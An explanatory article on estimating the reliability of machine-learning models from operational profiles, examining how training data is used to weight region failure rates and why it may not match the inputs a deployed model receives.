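# Training data as a stand-in for the inputs a deployed model will receive

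## What is an operational profile, and why does a reliability estimate need one?

An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that a piece of software will receive in use. Software engineers adopted the idea to measure reliability, which they express as a probability or rate of failure, and researchers have since applied it to machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A model's reliability depends on how often it receives each kind of input and how often it errs on that kind. Testers can measure the error rates before release, but they cannot observe future inputs, so assessors often use the training data, the examples from which the model learned, as a sample of them. The more closely the training data resembles the inputs that arrive later, the more trustworthy the estimate is.

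### Inputs and their probabilities

In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) define a program's input space as the set of all inputs it might receive. An input includes everything that can affect the output, including the program's internal state. For a procedure with two parameters, an input is a pair of values and the input space is part of a plane. A control program that reads two variables in each of 100 cycles has a far larger space, because one input is the whole sequence of readings and the space has 200 dimensions. Testers partly choose the boundaries of the space. An arcsine function has no correct answer for numbers outside the interval from −1 to +1, and testers include such numbers only if they care how the function behaves when misused.

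The operational profile assigns a probability to every point in this space. The simplest version treats successive inputs as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Strigini and Littlewood consider that a reasonable approximation for a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, since emergencies are far apart. The approximation is poor for a flight-control program, because each set of sensor readings closely resembles the one before it. In that case, they would often count a long stretch of readings as one input. Software that reads road signs from a moving car has the same problem, because consecutive camera frames show the same sign. A sensible solution is to count each approach to a sign as one input.

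Software reliability is a probability, even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that nobody can predict exactly which inputs will come, and nobody knows which of the untried inputs would cause a failure (anyone who knew could fix the fault). Similarly, a trained classifier with fixed parameters always gives the same answer to a given image, but its owner does not know which images it will receive.

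### The same faults, a different reliability

John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories built a method of software testing around the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and set out a procedure for drawing one up. A profile is often a list of operations with a probability beside each. In a set of slides, Musa (1999) showed part of a profile for a system that handles telephone calls. An answered voice call without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17, and a fax call 0.15.

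Suppose a fault in such a system makes it drop every fax. On Musa's figures, that fault causes 15 failures in every 100 operations. A customer with no fax machine runs the same faulty code but never sees a failure from it. Strigini and Littlewood define the size of a fault as the probability that an input will make that fault cause a failure. The size therefore depends on both the fault and the operational profile, and it changes when the system has different users.

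Faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures, so counting them is a poor way to measure reliability. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints figures that the IBM researcher E. N. Adams published in 1984 for nine software products. In each product, roughly a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The faults that caused failures most often, with a mean time to appearance of about 19 months, made up about 1% of the total or less. A team could remove many of the 5,000-year faults without any user noticing.

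Littlewood wrote that when people speak loosely of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that this reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. He gave the example of operating systems, since the same system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at the next. He added that, at the time, nobody could test a program in one environment and use the standard statistical models to predict its reliability in another. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, offered a partial remedy: a worst-case limit on failures, which is weaker than a prediction but can be rescaled when the pattern of use changes. The rescaling is based on the change in how often each segment of the program's code runs. In some cases, Bishop could derive a maximum failure rate that holds for any change in the profile.

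### The failure probability as a weighted sum

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the same idea as a formula for classifiers. Let $p(x)$ be the operational profile, the probability density that the next input is $x$. Let $I(x)$ equal 1 if the model misclassifies $x$ and 0 if it does not. The failure probability $\lambda$, the chance that the model errs on the next input it receives in use, is then

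$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the input space. In words: go through every possible input, keep those on which the model errs, and add up their probabilities. Where the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes an ordinary sum.

Nobody can carry out this calculation directly for images, because the inputs are far too many and their individual probabilities are unknown. Assessors therefore divide the input space into non-overlapping parts, here called regions (Zhao and colleagues say "cells"). Each region $i$ has two numbers. Its region weight $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in the region. Its region failure rate $f_i$ is the probability that the model errs on an input, given that the input lies there. Splitting the integral region by region gives

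$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i f_i$$

for $m$ regions whose weights add up to 1.

The sum is exact for any division of the space, but each region's failure rate $f_i$ is an average over the inputs in that region as they occur in use. If a region called "snow" includes both light flurries and blizzards, and the model fails mostly in blizzards, then the failure rate for snow depends on the proportion of each. A change of users can alter this proportion as well as the regions' weights. Zhao and colleagues limit the problem by making their regions very small and assuming that inputs are spread evenly within each. An assessor who uses a few broad regions and updates only their weights assumes that the mix of conditions inside each region has stayed the same.

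In an example with invented numbers, the developers of a classifier that reads road signs divide its input space into three regions by weather. They weight each region by its share of the training data.

| Region | Share of training data (weight) | Region failure rate | Contribution to failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.00070 |
| Rain | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.00145 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00200 |
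| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00415 |

The failure probability under the training shares is 0.00415, or about one misread sign in 241. Snow accounts for almost half of that probability but only 1% of the images, while clear weather accounts for about a sixth of it and 70% of the images. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the weight for snow, which is the smallest in the table and is based on the fewest examples.

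### Test accuracy already assumes a profile

Most published figures for a classifier's performance give its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, without an operational profile. Accuracy is easier to interpret if we distinguish training data, held-out test data and live inputs. Training data are the examples that developers use to fit the model. Held-out test data are labelled examples that developers keep back from training to check the model on cases it has not seen. Commonly, the training and test data come from a random split of one collection. Live inputs are those the model receives from users after release, usually without correct labels.

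Testing on held-out data reveals whether a model has only memorised its training examples, because such a model would do badly on new ones. But a random split gives the test set the same mixture of inputs as the training set, apart from chance variation. If one training image in a hundred shows snow, roughly one test image in a hundred will too. A good score is therefore evidence that the model copes with new inputs from that mixture, but it does not show what the mixture will be once the model is in use.

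The weighted sum makes this precise. Suppose that a test set of $N$ inputs has $n_i$ of them in region $i$, and that the model errs on $k_i$ of those. Its test error, which is 1 minus its accuracy, is

$$\frac{k_1 + \dots + k_m}{N} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{N} \cdot \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

The fraction $k_i/n_i$ estimates the region failure rate, and $n_i/N$ is used in place of the region weight. Ordinary test error is therefore already the weighted sum, with the test set's proportions as its weights, whether or not anyone chose those proportions to match live use. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues describe the usual accuracy test as a maximum-likelihood estimate of the failure probability, and note that it assumes the test set represents the operational profile.

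The road-sign classifier shows how much the mix of test inputs can change the measured error rate. A test set of 20,000 images in the training proportions has 14,000 clear, 5,800 rain and 200 snow images. At the failure rates in the table, the developers should expect 14, 29 and 40 errors, or 83 in all, for an accuracy of 99.6%. Another team, who want to compare performance across weather conditions, test the same model on 1,000 images from each region. They should expect 1, 5 and 200 errors, for an accuracy of 93.1%. Both teams measured correctly, but the second team's error rate is more than 16 times higher because snow makes up a third of their test set instead of 1%. Which figure is closer to the truth for a given fleet of cars depends on the weather they drive in.

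Musa and Ackerman told testers to select test cases in proportion to the frequencies in the operational profile, so that $n_i/N$ matches $w_i$ and the failure rate in the laboratory should match the rate in the field. To find faults faster, testers may instead limit repetition, which gives rare cases more than their share of the testing and makes the software fail more often than it will for customers. In their example project, this "testing compression" had a factor of two, so they expected failures in operation at half the rate measured in testing. This kind of correction is legitimate, but working out the factor requires some knowledge of the profile.

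### The condition in a safety standard

In safety engineering, the match between tests and use is an explicit condition. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, quote it from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control and protection systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing for software and highly recommends it for validating the software side of systems at safety integrity level 4, the most demanding level.

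The calculation concerns a system that responds to occasional demands, such as the reactor shutdown system described earlier. If the system handles $N$ test demands without a failure, an upper limit $q$ on its probability of failure per demand follows from

$$(1-q)^N = \alpha$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the level of confidence. For 99% confidence that the system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, testers need about 4,600 tests without failure. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, underwent 5,000 simulated demands in support of a claim at that level.

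Bishop and Povyakalo list five assumptions that the standard gives for this result when a system faces demands only rarely. The first is that the test data have the same distribution as the demands during operation. The others are that test runs are statistically independent, that testers have an adequate way of detecting failures, that there are more than 100 tests, and that none of them fails. The last four cause little trouble at a nuclear plant. Operators normally reset the protection system after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. The correct response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut the reactor down, so a failure is easy to recognise. The required number of tests is in the thousands anyway. Testers cannot satisfy the first assumption just by working more carefully in the laboratory, because the number of tests for each class of demand has to be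 proportional to how often that class will occur at the plant.

To see why the condition matters, suppose a protection system always fails on one class of demand and never on any other, and the test plan leaves that class out. The system will pass every test, whether there are 4,600 or 4 million, and the formula will give a smaller upper limit on its probability of failure as the number of tests grows. Its true probability of failure is the probability that a demand in operation belongs to the missing class, which tests on the other classes cannot reveal.

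Reactor engineers work from a list of the incidents that a protection system must handle, and they can try to estimate the frequency of each. The developers of an image classifier have no such list, but they do have a large collection of training images. Zhao and colleagues treat this collection as a random sample from the operational profile. This proxy assumption lets them estimate a density from the data and calculate the region weights from it, although they concede that the assumption may not hold in practice. If it holds for the road-sign classifier, 0.00415 is a forecast of how often the model will misread a sign on the road. If it doesn't, 0.00415 is still the correct error rate when 70% of signs appear in clear weather, 29% in rain and 1% in snow.

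## How does training data supply the weights in a reliability estimate?

Zhao and colleagues calculate each region's weight by estimating how densely the training examples lie there and multiplying that density by the region's size. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended this model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, with a different treatment of images and with trials on robots. The model also uses the training examples to determine how large the regions are, what the right answer is in each of them and, for images, which regions the assessors test.

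Dong and colleagues explain the steps using a small problem set by the transport company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are labelled points in a square with sides of length 1. Entrants receive a sample of points but not the distribution that produced them. They must train a classifier and state an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next random point. The points might represent traffic lights, where calling a red light green is dangerous and calling a green light red is only inconvenient, but Dong and colleagues count both as errors.

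### Regions smaller than the distance between classes

To count errors in a region, an assessor needs to know the correct label there. Nobody can label every possible input by hand, so the model assigns a known example's label to all inputs near it. This is safe if each region is too small to hold inputs from two classes.

The model therefore relies on class separation, the assumption that real inputs with different correct labels are always at least some minimum distance apart. The idea comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, who studied image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Robustness here means that small changes to an input don't change the classifier's answer. According to Dong and colleagues, the separation in those datasets was normally three to seven times the size of the changes robustness researchers usually test.

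For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues estimated the separation at 0.004013 and chose regions with sides of 0.004. That gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 square regions, each with an area of 0.000016. They measure distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences, so two points in one region are at most 0.004 apart.

The margin is only 0.3%. The separation is estimated as the smallest distance found between differently labelled points, so the estimate can shrink but not grow as more data arrive. In a denser synthetic dataset, Dong and colleagues measured a separation of 0.002001 and needed 500 × 500 regions. They recommend monitoring the separation during operation and redrawing the regions if it changes significantly. If two labels turn up in one region, the model sets that region's failure rate to 1, which is cautious.

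### From data points to region weights

The weights come from a kernel density estimate, a smooth estimate of a probability density made by placing a small bump on every data point and averaging the bumps. For $n$ data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in $d$ dimensions, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

The kernel $K$ is the shape of the bump, here a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both print the formula with $nh$ as the divisor, which is correct for one dimension. The Siemens square has two dimensions, so the divisor should be $nh^2$.

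An exact region weight would be the integral of the density over the region. Since the regions are tiny and all the same size, the model takes the density at the region's centre $c_i$ and multiplies it by the region's volume $v$ (its area, in two dimensions):

$$\hat w_i = \hat p(c_i)\, v$$

This calculation uses the positions of the data points but not their labels, so an assessor with a better sample of future inputs could use that sample without paying anyone to label it.

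The result describes live inputs only under the proxy assumption. Dong and colleagues state this as their Assumption 2, that the dataset "is collected and sampled based on the OP" (operational profile). They repeat the earlier warning that this "may not hold in practice", because developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model performs well on every category. They adopt the assumption in the Siemens example for brevity and say that an assessor could relax it by reweighting the data or by estimating the profile from inputs received in operation.

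The weights also have sampling error, because another dataset of the same size would give a slightly different density. Dong and colleagues measure this error with the bootstrap. They draw new datasets from the original one with replacement, refit the density to each, and calculate how much the fitted densities vary. The variance of a region's weight is then $v^2$ times the variance of the density at its centre.

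### Failure rates, including those of empty regions

To estimate a region's failure rate, the assessor draws $s$ random points from the region, runs the classifier on each, and takes the share that it gets wrong:

$$\hat f_i = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{s}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[f_i] \approx \frac{\hat f_i (1 - \hat f_i)}{s - 1}$$

The points come from a uniform distribution over the region. Dong and colleagues think this is usually reasonable because inputs so close together differ only by noise, but they accept that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow a different distribution.

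Simple random sampling is impractical when errors are very rare. Around one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues estimated a failure rate of $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$, so an assessor drawing points at random would need more than $10^{18}$ of them to expect a single error. For images they used a method from *A statistical approach to assessing neural network robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019), which estimates the probability in stages. It finds points where the classifier is closer than usual to an error, searches around them for points that are closer still, and multiplies together the proportions that pass each stage. If one point in ten passes each time, 18 stages give an estimate of $10^{-18}$.

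All of this requires a correct label for the region. A region that contains data points takes their label, but an empty region has no points to supply one. Dong and colleagues expect most empty regions to stay empty however much data arrives, because few small regions of an image space correspond to physically plausible pictures. But some will receive inputs after deployment, and a kernel density estimate gives them positive weight because the bump it places on each data point extends well beyond that point.

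To label an empty region, the model has the classifier label random points in it and treats the most common answer as correct. If the classifier labels every point green and the true label is red, the region's failure rate is 1, but the model treats green as correct and estimates the rate as 0. With two classes, the estimated failure rate can never exceed one half. The method therefore detects disagreement among the classifier's answers but misses any error the classifier makes consistently.

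Dong and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every region. They concede that this assumption is strong if the input space has "failure regions" where the classifier performs very badly, and they suggest collecting more human labels there. The assessor would first have to find those regions, but without labels their test results look the same as those from a region where the classifier is always right.

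### Combining means and variances

The weights and failure rates in the weighted sum are now both estimates, so the model combines their means and variances. Dong and colleagues assume that all the weights and failure rates are independent unknown quantities, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \mathbb{E}[f_i]^2\, \mathbb{V}[w_i] + \mathbb{E}[w_i]^2\, \mathbb{V}[f_i] + \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\mathbb{V}[f_i] \Big)$$

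The first term in the variance comes from uncertainty about the weights, the second from uncertainty about the failure rates, and the third from both together. Treating $\lambda$ as approximately normal, an upper bound with confidence $1 - \alpha$ is

$$U_{1-\alpha} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z_{1-\alpha} \sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

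### Results on the unit square

Dong and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens points and to two more synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. They compared the weighted estimate with the classifier's error on held-out test data and with an unweighted average, in which every region counts equally.

| Dataset | Regions | Test error | Unweighted average failure rate | Weighted estimate |
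|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse synthetic | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense synthetic | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

Weighting raised the Siemens estimate by 64% because errors cluster along the class boundary, which runs near the middle of the square, where the data are densest. On the sparse dataset, the estimated density was nearly flat, so weighting made little difference.

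The Siemens test error is nearly four times the weighted estimate, though both figures estimate the same failure probability if the test points came from the same distribution as the rest of the dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' robustness: small changes to an input rarely alter their answers, and the reliability estimate depends mostly on that evidence. But a classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout a region. The voting rule would record no errors there, while a labelled test point would reveal the mistake.

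The bandwidth strongly affects the weights. Dong and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.2, fifty times the side of a region, by cross-validation, which fits the density to part of the data and scores it on the rest. As a result, only about 0.006% of a data point's weight falls in its own region, and 39% is spread over the nearest 7,850 regions or so. A point on the edge of the square loses half its weight to the outside, where there are no regions, and the published formulas for this version do not rescale the total to 1.

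A wide bandwidth suits data that vary slowly across the square because it averages out chance clusters, but it also erases real ones. Suppose 10% of live inputs fall in a patch 0.02 wide at the centre of the square and the rest are spread evenly. The 25 regions in the patch should have a combined weight of about 0.1. Even with a perfectly representative dataset, a bandwidth of 0.2 would give them about 0.0005, which is about 200 times too little. If the classifier failed on a tenth of the inputs in the patch, those failures would add 0.01 to the true failure probability but only about 0.00005 to the estimate. A simple count of the dataset's points in the patch would have shown the cluster that the smoothing removed.

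The bandwidth also limits how much weighting can raise the estimate. A Gaussian bump of width 0.2 in two dimensions has a maximum density of about 3.98, so no region can weigh more than 3.98 times the average. The weighted estimate for the Siemens points therefore could not exceed 3.98 × 0.002982, or about 0.0119, wherever the data lay, which is well below the test error of 0.0180. Different weights at this bandwidth could not have raised the estimate to the test error, so the region failure rates are a more likely cause of the gap.

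### Checking the published upper bounds

Dong and colleagues publish a 97.5% upper bound for each dataset, next to a column headed with the symbol for variance. Their formula reproduces the published bounds only if the entries in that column are standard deviations rather than variances.

| Dataset | Entry in the variance column | Published bound | Bound if the entry is a standard deviation | Bound if it is a variance |
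|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse synthetic | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| Dense synthetic | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

Rounding in the column accounts for the differences in the last digit. The match could mean that the heading is wrong, or that the variances are correct and the square root was forgotten, which would make the bounds much too low. A wrong heading is more likely because the weights are so small. No region in the Siemens example can weigh more than about 0.000064, so the variance formula gives less than 0.000001, even with only two sample points per region. An entry of 0.000004 is too large to be a variance from that formula but plausible as a standard deviation.

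The bounds probably follow correctly from the formula, but they are remarkably tight. The Siemens bound is less than 0.2% above the estimate, although the test error is almost four times as high. The formula has no term for the chance that the proxy assumption is false or that the voting rule produced the wrong labels.

It also treats the weights as independent, but at this bandwidth they aren't. Neighbouring regions take their weights from almost the same data points, so a chance surplus of points in one area raises thousands of weights together. The variance formula leaves out this shared error. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify in practice and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

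### What changes with images

Dividing the whole input space into regions is impossible for images. An MNIST image, a handwritten digit from a standard collection of 70,000, has 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's brightness range in half would produce $2^{784}$ regions, or about $10^{236}$. Nearly all of them would be empty in any realistic dataset, and density estimates from so few points in so many dimensions would be very poor.

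Both versions of the model therefore estimate the density in a compressed space. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. Dong and colleagues used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They fitted the kernel density estimate to these lists, so an image's density depended on how many similar images the dataset contained. They then reconstructed each image and defined its region as all images whose pixels differed from the reconstruction by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Both limits are below the class separations they had measured, 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10.

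Testing every such region takes a lot of computation, so assessors choose some of them. In their 2021 experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested only the regions with the highest estimated weight. On MNIST, the unweighted average failure rate was 0.107 and the weighted estimate was 0.037. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.238 and 0.234. Weighting changes the estimate when the density is uneven and the failure rate varies with it. Dong and colleagues later found very uneven weights on MNIST and much more even ones on CIFAR-10.

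Developers who use the weights to choose which regions to test rely on the proxy assumption a second time, because the dataset then also determines where they look for failures. If the road-sign classifier's developers had tested only the two weather regions with the largest weights, clear and rain, they would have left out snow and estimated a failure probability of 0.0022 instead of 0.00415. If the fleet later moved somewhere snowy, they could not correct the estimate by changing the weights, because they would have no failure rate for snow.

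Dong and colleagues chose regions at random from those around the data points instead. With $k$ tested regions, their estimate is the weighted average

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mathbb{E}[f_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1. For the variance, Dong and colleagues consider only the choice of regions and assume that errors in the individual weights and failure rates are negligible.

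Choosing regions at random removes the bias towards heavily weighted regions that came from testing only those at the top of the list. But the estimate still counts the density of the data twice. Every region surrounds a data point, so parts of the input space with many images already supply many regions, and weighting each region by its density favours those parts again. If the proxy assumption holds, a plain average over randomly chosen data points is already an average over the operational profile, for the same reason that ordinary test error is. The weighted formula would be right if the regions were chosen evenly from the whole input space.

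In the road-sign example, if the three weather regions are equally large, density is proportional to each one's share of the data. A random sample of images is about 70% clear, 29% rain and 1% snow, and a plain average of the failure rates gives the correct 0.00415. Adding the density weights reduces the effective share of snow from 1% to less than 0.02% and lowers the estimate to 0.0016. Dong and colleagues warn that building the list of regions from the data can introduce bias, but they do not discuss this effect.

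The next table gives the results for two kinds of training. Adversarial training makes the classifier more robust by replacing the training images with versions deliberately altered to mislead it.

| Dataset | Training | Test error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

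For the normally trained MNIST classifier, the estimate is about a fiftieth of the test error. It is also far below the 0.037 that Zhao and colleagues reported for MNIST, but the two results are not strictly comparable because the regions were chosen differently. Using the density twice could explain some of the gap between the estimate and the test error, if the classifier does best on the most common kinds of digit.

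On CIFAR-10 the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the weighted estimate by more than two-thirds. The test error comes from real photographs, while the weighted estimate comes from reconstructed ones with random pixel changes. Which classifier is more reliable in use depends on how often live images contain similar disturbances. The region weights don't capture this frequency, because it depends on the distribution inside each region, where the model uses uniform noise.

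### Trials on vehicles and a medical tool

Dong and colleagues also applied the image version to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They collected training images in one simulated pool and built a separate simulated tank for the test missions. For the reliability estimate, they used images from extensive simulated testing and compressed each to 8 numbers. They found a fairly flat density, so weighting had little effect, as on CIFAR-10.

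In a second study, which used a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, the weighted and unweighted results differed. Adversarial training cut the detector's mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, from about 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. The loss was large enough that the reliability estimate indicated possible harm from this training, whereas it had shown an improvement in the underwater study.

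The third application was CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its model is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. Dong and colleagues found their estimate equivalent to one from 100,000 simple random samples, which is useful evidence that the calculation works. But simple random sampling also draws its inputs from an assumed distribution, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether that distribution matches the patients who arrive at a hospital. None of the three studies compared a forecast with the failure rate that users later experienced, which would be the most direct test of the weights.

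### Later work on language models

Researchers have since applied the weighted sum to large language models, taking the weights from other sources. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the 2021 classifier model and defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar division to systems in which several language models work together. The assessor groups inputs by features that predict difficulty, such as task type, and takes the weights from a log of past use or a profile the team declares. Because a short log gives little information about rare groups, the method does not rely on a single prior belief about how often each group occurs.

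Groups of this kind are much broader than the regions in the classifier model, so the mix of inputs within each one matters more. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) keeps small-scale robustness in the research programme because treating different inputs as the same task hides how much a model's behaviour varies between them. Zhao et al. (2021) relied on an assumption for the weights, but Zhao now writes that assessors need a justified link between how they sampled their tests and the operational profile to support a reliability claim.

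## Why would training data match live inputs, and why might it not?

Assessors take region weights from training data mainly because it is often the only large collection of realistic inputs available before release. Its examples are also labeled, so the same data can supply the failure rates.

The proxy assumption is sometimes close to correct. Suppose a company records a random sample of the inputs to a service, trains a new model on them and installs it in the same service the next day. Every input had the same chance of entering the dataset, and the service has hardly changed since, so the region weights have only sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

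*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, and classified one message from each. It left out minors, logged-out visitors, deleted conversations and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. The sample was meant for studying usage, but if OpenAI trained or tested its next model on one like it, the data would roughly match the live inputs from users who weren't excluded.

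Even then, the weights depend on what counts as one input. If one message is sampled from each conversation, a message in a ten-message conversation is a tenth as likely to be chosen as a message that stands alone. This affects each topic's share of the sample, because conversations on some topics are longer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Translation made up 9.06% of the conversations and tutoring 5.85%. But tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35, so tutoring accounted for about 50% more turns than translation.

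### Datasets that developers shape on purpose

Developers usually choose training data to teach a model, which often requires different proportions of inputs than the model will receive in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) say in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that this mismatch is common because developers normally balance the categories in training data.

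*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trains and tests language models on step-by-step instructions. It extracted procedures from 980,000 web pages spread equally over 14 topics and put 500 procedures per topic into a test set. Food and industrial work therefore each make up 7.1% of the tests, although users probably ask about cooking more often than about waterproofing a basement. A balanced test set is good for finding a model's weak topics, but its average score predicts performance only for users who divide their questions equally among the 14.

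Rare cases create a similar conflict. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) tried out its quality guideline on BDD100K, a public set of 100,000 driving images. Its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021) lists 713,211 cars and 136 trains in the training images. Object detectors trained on these images learned to recognise cars at the expense of other objects. AIST advised developers to keep the real-life distribution but also to include enough examples of safety-critical scenes, such as a pedestrian on the road when the traffic light is green. Adding examples of these rare scenes moves the dataset further from the real-life distribution.

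If the developers of the road-sign classifier included every snow image ten times, the share of snow in their data would rise from 1% to about 9%. They could easily correct the weights by dividing the snow count by ten, but another team that downloaded the finished dataset might not know to do this.

Filtering is harder to reverse, because it can remove a kind of input altogether. Chang and colleagues kept 351,162 procedures, about 36% of the number of pages they started with. They removed procedures that depended on a particular product or organisation, required clicking through software, or called for open-ended creative work. Their reasons were sensible, because menus change and it is hard to judge whether a creative task has succeeded. But people ask chatbots how to use particular programs, and an assessor who took weights from this dataset would give those requests almost no weight.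 Such filters also tend to remove the inputs on which errors are hardest to detect, so their effect on a reliability estimate is hard to guess.

The public version of WildChat that Ma and colleagues describe excludes conversations flagged as toxic. This protects readers and users, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to how often a chatbot will receive abusive messages.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated examples, discards the frequencies that make up an operational profile. If a thousand users send the same request, a deduplicated dataset counts it once. Researchers might still want to remove repeats. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that the later months of WildChat contain huge spikes of prompts with identical templates, apparently from programs rather than people, for tasks such as translation. To avoid most of them, the study used only conversations from before September 2024. This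 was reasonable for research on conversation, but those prompts were live inputs for the chatbot's operator, and a fault on one template could have caused a failure every time the program ran.

Augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples. In another AIST trial, developers building a system to find scratches and dents in metal products had few images of defects, so they relied on augmentation to cover more variations. The share of defects in a dataset like this depends on how many copies the developers make, so it can differ from the share on the factory's production line.

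In AIST's trial with house prices, the training data was biased, so the developers narrowed the application's scope to the houses the data represented well. Restricting use like this can make training data a better stand-in for live inputs, if somebody enforces the restriction.

### Data from other places, cameras and simulators

Developers often use data collected elsewhere because it has the labels they need. For its driving trial, AIST wanted images labelled with weather and time of day. Only two of the datasets it compared had both labels, and one of these had no object labels, so AIST chose BDD100K. The comparison did not cover how closely each dataset's images resembled the roads where a future car would drive.

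The choice of dataset then influenced the list of conditions the system had to handle. AIST's team had included heat haze, but BDD100K had no category for it. The team judged heat haze very unlikely and deleted it from the list. That may be a fair judgement for many roads but would be a bad one for a fleet in a desert, and the team could not have learned that from the dataset.

A different camera can also change the inputs, even when the roads stay the same. AIST sorted its images into five brightness bands. A camera with a longer exposure would move some images of the same street at the same hour into a brighter band, which would change the weights of the bands.

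With simulated data, the simulator's operator also chooses how often each kind of scene appears, such as the share of drives with snow. Zhao and colleagues still expect realistic simulation to help developers learn the profile, and it can supply examples of rare conditions, but developers need evidence from outside the simulator to set the frequencies. Training and deployment locations can also differ. The underwater vehicle that Dong and colleagues simulated trained in a pool but carried out its mission in a tank.

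### Why a held-out test set cannot reveal the mismatch

AIST's counts for BDD100K show that a held-out set can closely repeat the biases of the training data. The held-out set here is the 10,000 validation images in the table, compared with 70,000 images for training.

| Object | Share of training labels | Share of validation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| Person | 7.10% | 7.15% |
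| Truck | 2.33% | 2.29% |
| Bus | 0.91% | 0.86% |
| Train | 0.011% | 0.008% |

Only the share of trains differs much in relative terms, and the validation images contain just 15 of them. These figures show that the training and validation images resemble each other, but an assessor might mistake that for evidence that the dataset represents live inputs.

Suppose two companies buy the same detector, one for trucks on motorways and the other for buses in a city with trams. The training data, validation data and score are the same for both, but at least one company's inputs must have a different profile from the dataset's. Comparing the training data with the validation data cannot show which company that is, because neither contains information about either fleet. Even if the two matched on every measurable property, that would show only that the split was random.

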